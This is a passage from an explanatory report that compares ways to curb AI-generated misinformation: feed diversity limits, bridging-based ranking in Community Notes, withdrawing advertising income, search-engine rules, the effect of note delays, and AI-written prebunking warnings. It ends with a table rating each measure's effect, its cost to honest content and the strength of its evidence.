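On its own, the minimum number of sources removes article 4, an honest article from a newspaper that already has a place, and leaves all three unreliable articles in the feed. Site V counts as added diversity, and an owner with fifty site names could meet the minimum alone. The limit on unreliable sources removes articles 2 and 5, but Newspaper A then takes three of the five places. With both rules, the volunteers' newsletter gets a place. The total score is 14% lower than in the first feed, which is roughly the share of expected engagement the platform loses.

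A minimum number of viewpoints would work the same way, except that someone would have to decide which viewpoint each article expresses and which viewpoints count. Without a separate limit on unreliable content, a baseless theory about vaccines could qualify as an additional viewpoint.

The platform also has to know which sources are reliable, but a new newsletter may not have a rating yet. If the platform treats unrated sources as unreliable, broadcaster D's article replaces the newsletter's and the total score falls only from 3.65 to 3.60. A platform that tracked only engagement would hardly notice this change, even though it shuts out the kind of publisher that cheap generation helps. If the platform treats every unrated site as reliable, a content farm can escape the limit by changing its name. A sensible compromise is to show new sources to small audiences and have people check the ones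 that do well.

De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to build goals such as fairness into the score rather than impose them as fixed limits at every step. In the example, the platform could subtract a penalty from each unreliable article's score. A penalty of 0.2 removes only article 5, and a penalty of 0.4 also removes article 2. Article 1 survives both, so the penalty is least effective against the falsehood most likely to go viral. A fixed limit is safer against serious falsehoods, and it works even if recommenders start to favour machine-written fakes, as they did in the simulation by Hu and colleagues.

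The evidence for these rules is mostly theoretical or comes from simulations. De Pasquale and colleagues accept that enforcing balance at every step may cut engagement considerably at first, but argue that a healthier mix of users and creators could help the platform in the long run. The benefit of forcing diversity into a feed also depends on how narrow the feed was already. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite reviews in which some recommenders narrowed what people saw and others kept it varied.

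### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another approach, often called bridging-based ranking, avoids having to rate sources. It rewards content that people on opposing sides both approve of. X uses it to decide which Community Notes to show, with a model that predicts how rater *u* will judge note *n*:

rating = *μ* + *a*ᵤ + *b*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ

Here *μ* (mu) is the average rating and *a*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The last term is the part of the rating that comes from taking sides, which is large and positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The remaining term, *b*ₙ, is the note's appeal to both sides, and X shows a note only if *b*ₙ is high enough. The model infers the sides from how people have rated earlier notes, so X doesn't ask raters about their politics.

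Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. One note is approved by 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and a second by 70% of each. The first note wins a simple vote count, 74 to 70. In a simplified version of the model, with *f*ᵤ at 1 for the left and −1 for the right and the first two terms at zero, *b*ₙ is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so the first note scores 0.5 and the second 0.7. A campaign can't get its note shown just by recruiting more people from its own side.

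A platform could rank whole feeds this way, but agreement between opponents isn't the same as truth, and important reporting is often unwelcome to somebody. A true report that embarrasses one party might get approval from 95% of one side and 25% of the other, for a score of 0.6. A bland article that 70% of each side likes would rank above it.

Minority views could lose more visibility. If two large camps each make up 48% of users and a linguistic minority makes up 4%, an article about the minority's schools might get approval from 95% of the minority but only 30% of everyone else, or about 33% overall. An ordinary personalised feed would at least show the article to members of the minority, because it predicts that they will like it, whereas a feed ranked only by cross-group approval would show it to almost nobody. De Pasquale and colleagues note that even ordinary recommenders can underestimate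 how useful items are to minority users and people with niche interests.

This objection is weaker for Community Notes, which add information to a post without removing the post. Using cross-group approval only to choose corrections, rather than everything people see, keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm to minorities.

### Cutting off the money

Withholding advertising income can make content farms publish less without anyone having to judge each article. Science Feedback estimated how often platforms withhold it from accounts that meet their size requirements for earning money.

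| Platform | Low-credibility accounts that appear to earn money | High-credibility accounts that appear to earn money |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 81% | 90% |
| Facebook | 22% | 51% |

If low-credibility accounts would otherwise earn money as often as other accounts, YouTube's rules keep about 10% of them from doing so, and Facebook's rules about 57%. But some accounts may not want advertising, and Science Feedback had to infer these figures from public signs because the platforms had not answered its requests for data. Science Feedback has no such figures for TikTok, which accounted for 69% of the 34 million views of AI-generated misinformation in its sample.

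Cheap generation makes partial enforcement less effective. In the earlier invented example, an unchecked article costs $10 and brings in $30, so publishing such articles becomes unprofitable once more than two thirds of them lose their advertising. If 81% keep it, the figure for YouTube, the average income is $24.30 and the publisher still makes a good profit. If 22% keep it, the figure for Facebook, the average income is $6.60 and the publisher loses money. But if each article costs only 10 cents to produce, the platform would have to remove advertising from more than 99.6% of them to make publishing unprofitable.

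Wrongly cutting off advertising hurts honest publishers most, because checking facts leaves them with thin margins. If an honest article costs $29 to produce and earns $30 from advertising, a 5% chance of wrongly losing that income lowers the average to $28.50, which is less than the article cost. Platforms should therefore give reasons for their decisions, offer a quick appeal, and consider an account's record rather than react to one error. Cutting off advertising also does little to stop governments and campaigns, which don't depend on advertising income.

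### Search engines and mass-produced pages

Search engines can cut off a site's readers as well as its income. In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which covers sites that produce many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users, whether people or machines write them. A related rule covers people who buy expired web addresses and fill them with poor content to exploit the old site's reputation. Both rules concern conduct rather than the use of AI, so they are unlikely to affect a village newsletter that uses a model to write up five council meetings a month.

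Google estimated in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This figure combines the effects of the new rules and changes to ranking, and it measures quality rather than truth. A rule against mass-produced content doesn't apply to a site that writes one carefully invented story. The rules have also not ended the business of running low-quality AI pages for advertising money. Flynn and Fischer's count of advertising requests from such pages more than quadrupled between January and September 2026.

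Honest sites can lose readers too. Several independent publishers, including the product-testing site HouseFresh, said in 2024 that they had lost most of their search traffic after Google's updates. Google's policy lists automatically translated pages with little added value as an example of abuse. A charity that machine-translates thousands of pages of health advice into small languages could look much like a content farm, although its pages might be the only ones on the subject that some people can read. A search engine can't tell the two apart by volume, so it has to assess who publishes the pages and whether readers find them useful.

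### Community Notes

Notes on X work well once people can see them. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024) found that a note cut further reposts by almost half and made users 80% more likely to delete the post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared. But over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened.

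The effect of delay is easy to calculate if the rate of reposting halves every *h* hours. A note that appears after *t* hours and cuts later reposts by a share *e* reduces the total by

*e* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If a note prevents 46% of later reposts (*e* = 0.46) and the rate of reposting halves every six hours (an invented figure), a note added after 3 hours prevents about 33% of all reposts. A note added after 12 hours prevents about 12%, and one added after 24 hours prevents about 3%. Adding notes sooner could therefore prevent more reposts than making them more persuasive.

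*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no clear evidence that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. Delays in showing notes may explain this. Many misleading posts also never get a visible note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which users had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing the notes to all users on 209 of these posts (74%). Requiring agreement between users who usually disagree protects honest authors from partisan notes, but it is slow and works worst on the most divisive subjects.

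Since 2025, X has let AI programs draft Community Notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. This can make notes faster to write, but it doesn't shorten the time raters take to agree on them.

### Warnings before the falsehood

A warning that people read before they meet a falsehood, often called prebunking, avoids the problem of delay. In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis publicised an experiment, run with the California Institute of Technology before the 2024 election, that tested whether a language model can write such warnings (Savat, 2026, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*). The researchers assigned each of 4,293 registered American voters one of five rumours, about matters such as voter fraud, hacking and voting machines. Some voters first read a short AI-written article that explained what was wrong with the rumour,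 while others read a neutral article about remote work and city planning. Both groups then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who had read the neutral article, and fell slightly among those who had read the warning. The warning therefore cancelled the whole effect of the false article, though that effect was small. A week later the benefit was smaller but still present.

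Once experts had refined the model's instructions, its warnings were as persuasive without further human review as with it. That makes it practical to write a warning for each new rumour, but somebody still has to check the facts, because an inaccurate warning might also persuade people.

The five rumours were old enough for the researchers to prepare for them, but nobody could have written a specific warning about the fake video in which an Irish presidential candidate withdrew three days before the vote. Warnings can instead explain a general technique, such as fake announcements just before an election. Baird and colleagues find strong evidence for this approach, but say its effects fade unless people get reminders. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants,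 in which written and video warnings could still work after a month. Warnings in the form of a game faded faster, and reminders slowed the loss.

Corrections made after a falsehood appears also help, but only partly. Baird and colleagues describe a "continued influence effect", in which a claim keeps influencing people's beliefs and behaviour even after they accept that it was wrong. Corrections work best when they come quickly, from a source people trust, and explain what actually happened. The effects of a conversation may last longer than those of a short text. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It is difficult to get believers to start such a conversation outside an experiment.

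Corrections and specific warnings do little harm to honest publishers because they don't remove any content. They probably also cast less doubt on other news than the general warnings about AI that Tulin and colleagues tested.

### The measures compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, because hardly any study tests two of these measures on the same content. "Honest content lost" includes accurate articles that stay online but lose readers or credibility.

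| Measure | Falsehood reduced | Honest content lost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible AI labels | Little, since most deceptive posts carry none | Some, because readers trust accurate labelled articles less | Moderate, from survey experiments |
| Signed records and watermarks | Little for articles, more for pictures with a known source | Little | Strong on how they work, weak on their effect on readers |
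| Removing text that an AI detector flags | Little, unless AI text is false much more often than human text | Very high | Strong on detection, weak on the effect on falsehood |
| Using a detector of false content to choose what to check | Possibly moderate | Little, if people make the decision | Weak, from older models and mostly celebrity news |
| Model refusals | Little against determined propagandists, some against casual users | Moderate, including satire, fiction and political criticism | Moderate on refusal rates, weak on the effect on falsehood |
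| Minimum number of sources in a feed | None on its own | Little, mainly extra articles from the same publisher | Weak, mostly theory and simulations |
| Limit on unreliable sources in a feed | Possibly high, if the ratings are good | Little for established outlets, high for unrated newcomers | Weak, mostly theory and simulations |
| Ranking feeds by cross-group approval | Unknown | Possibly high for minority views and unwelcome truths | Weak |
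| Withdrawing advertising income | Possibly high for content farms, little for governments and campaigns | Moderate if platforms make mistakes and appeals are slow | Weak, since platforms share little data |
| Search rules on mass-produced pages | Moderate for content farms, little for single invented stories | Some small sites and bulk translations | Weak, mainly Google's own estimate |
| Community Notes | Almost half of later reposts, but about 12% of all reposts of a post with a note | Very little | Strong for posts with notes, mixed for the whole platform |
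| Specific warnings in advance | Small to moderate, fading over weeks | Very little | Strong for belief in experiments, weak for behaviour |
| Corrections afterwards | Moderate but incomplete | Very little | Strong for belief in experiments, weak for behaviour |
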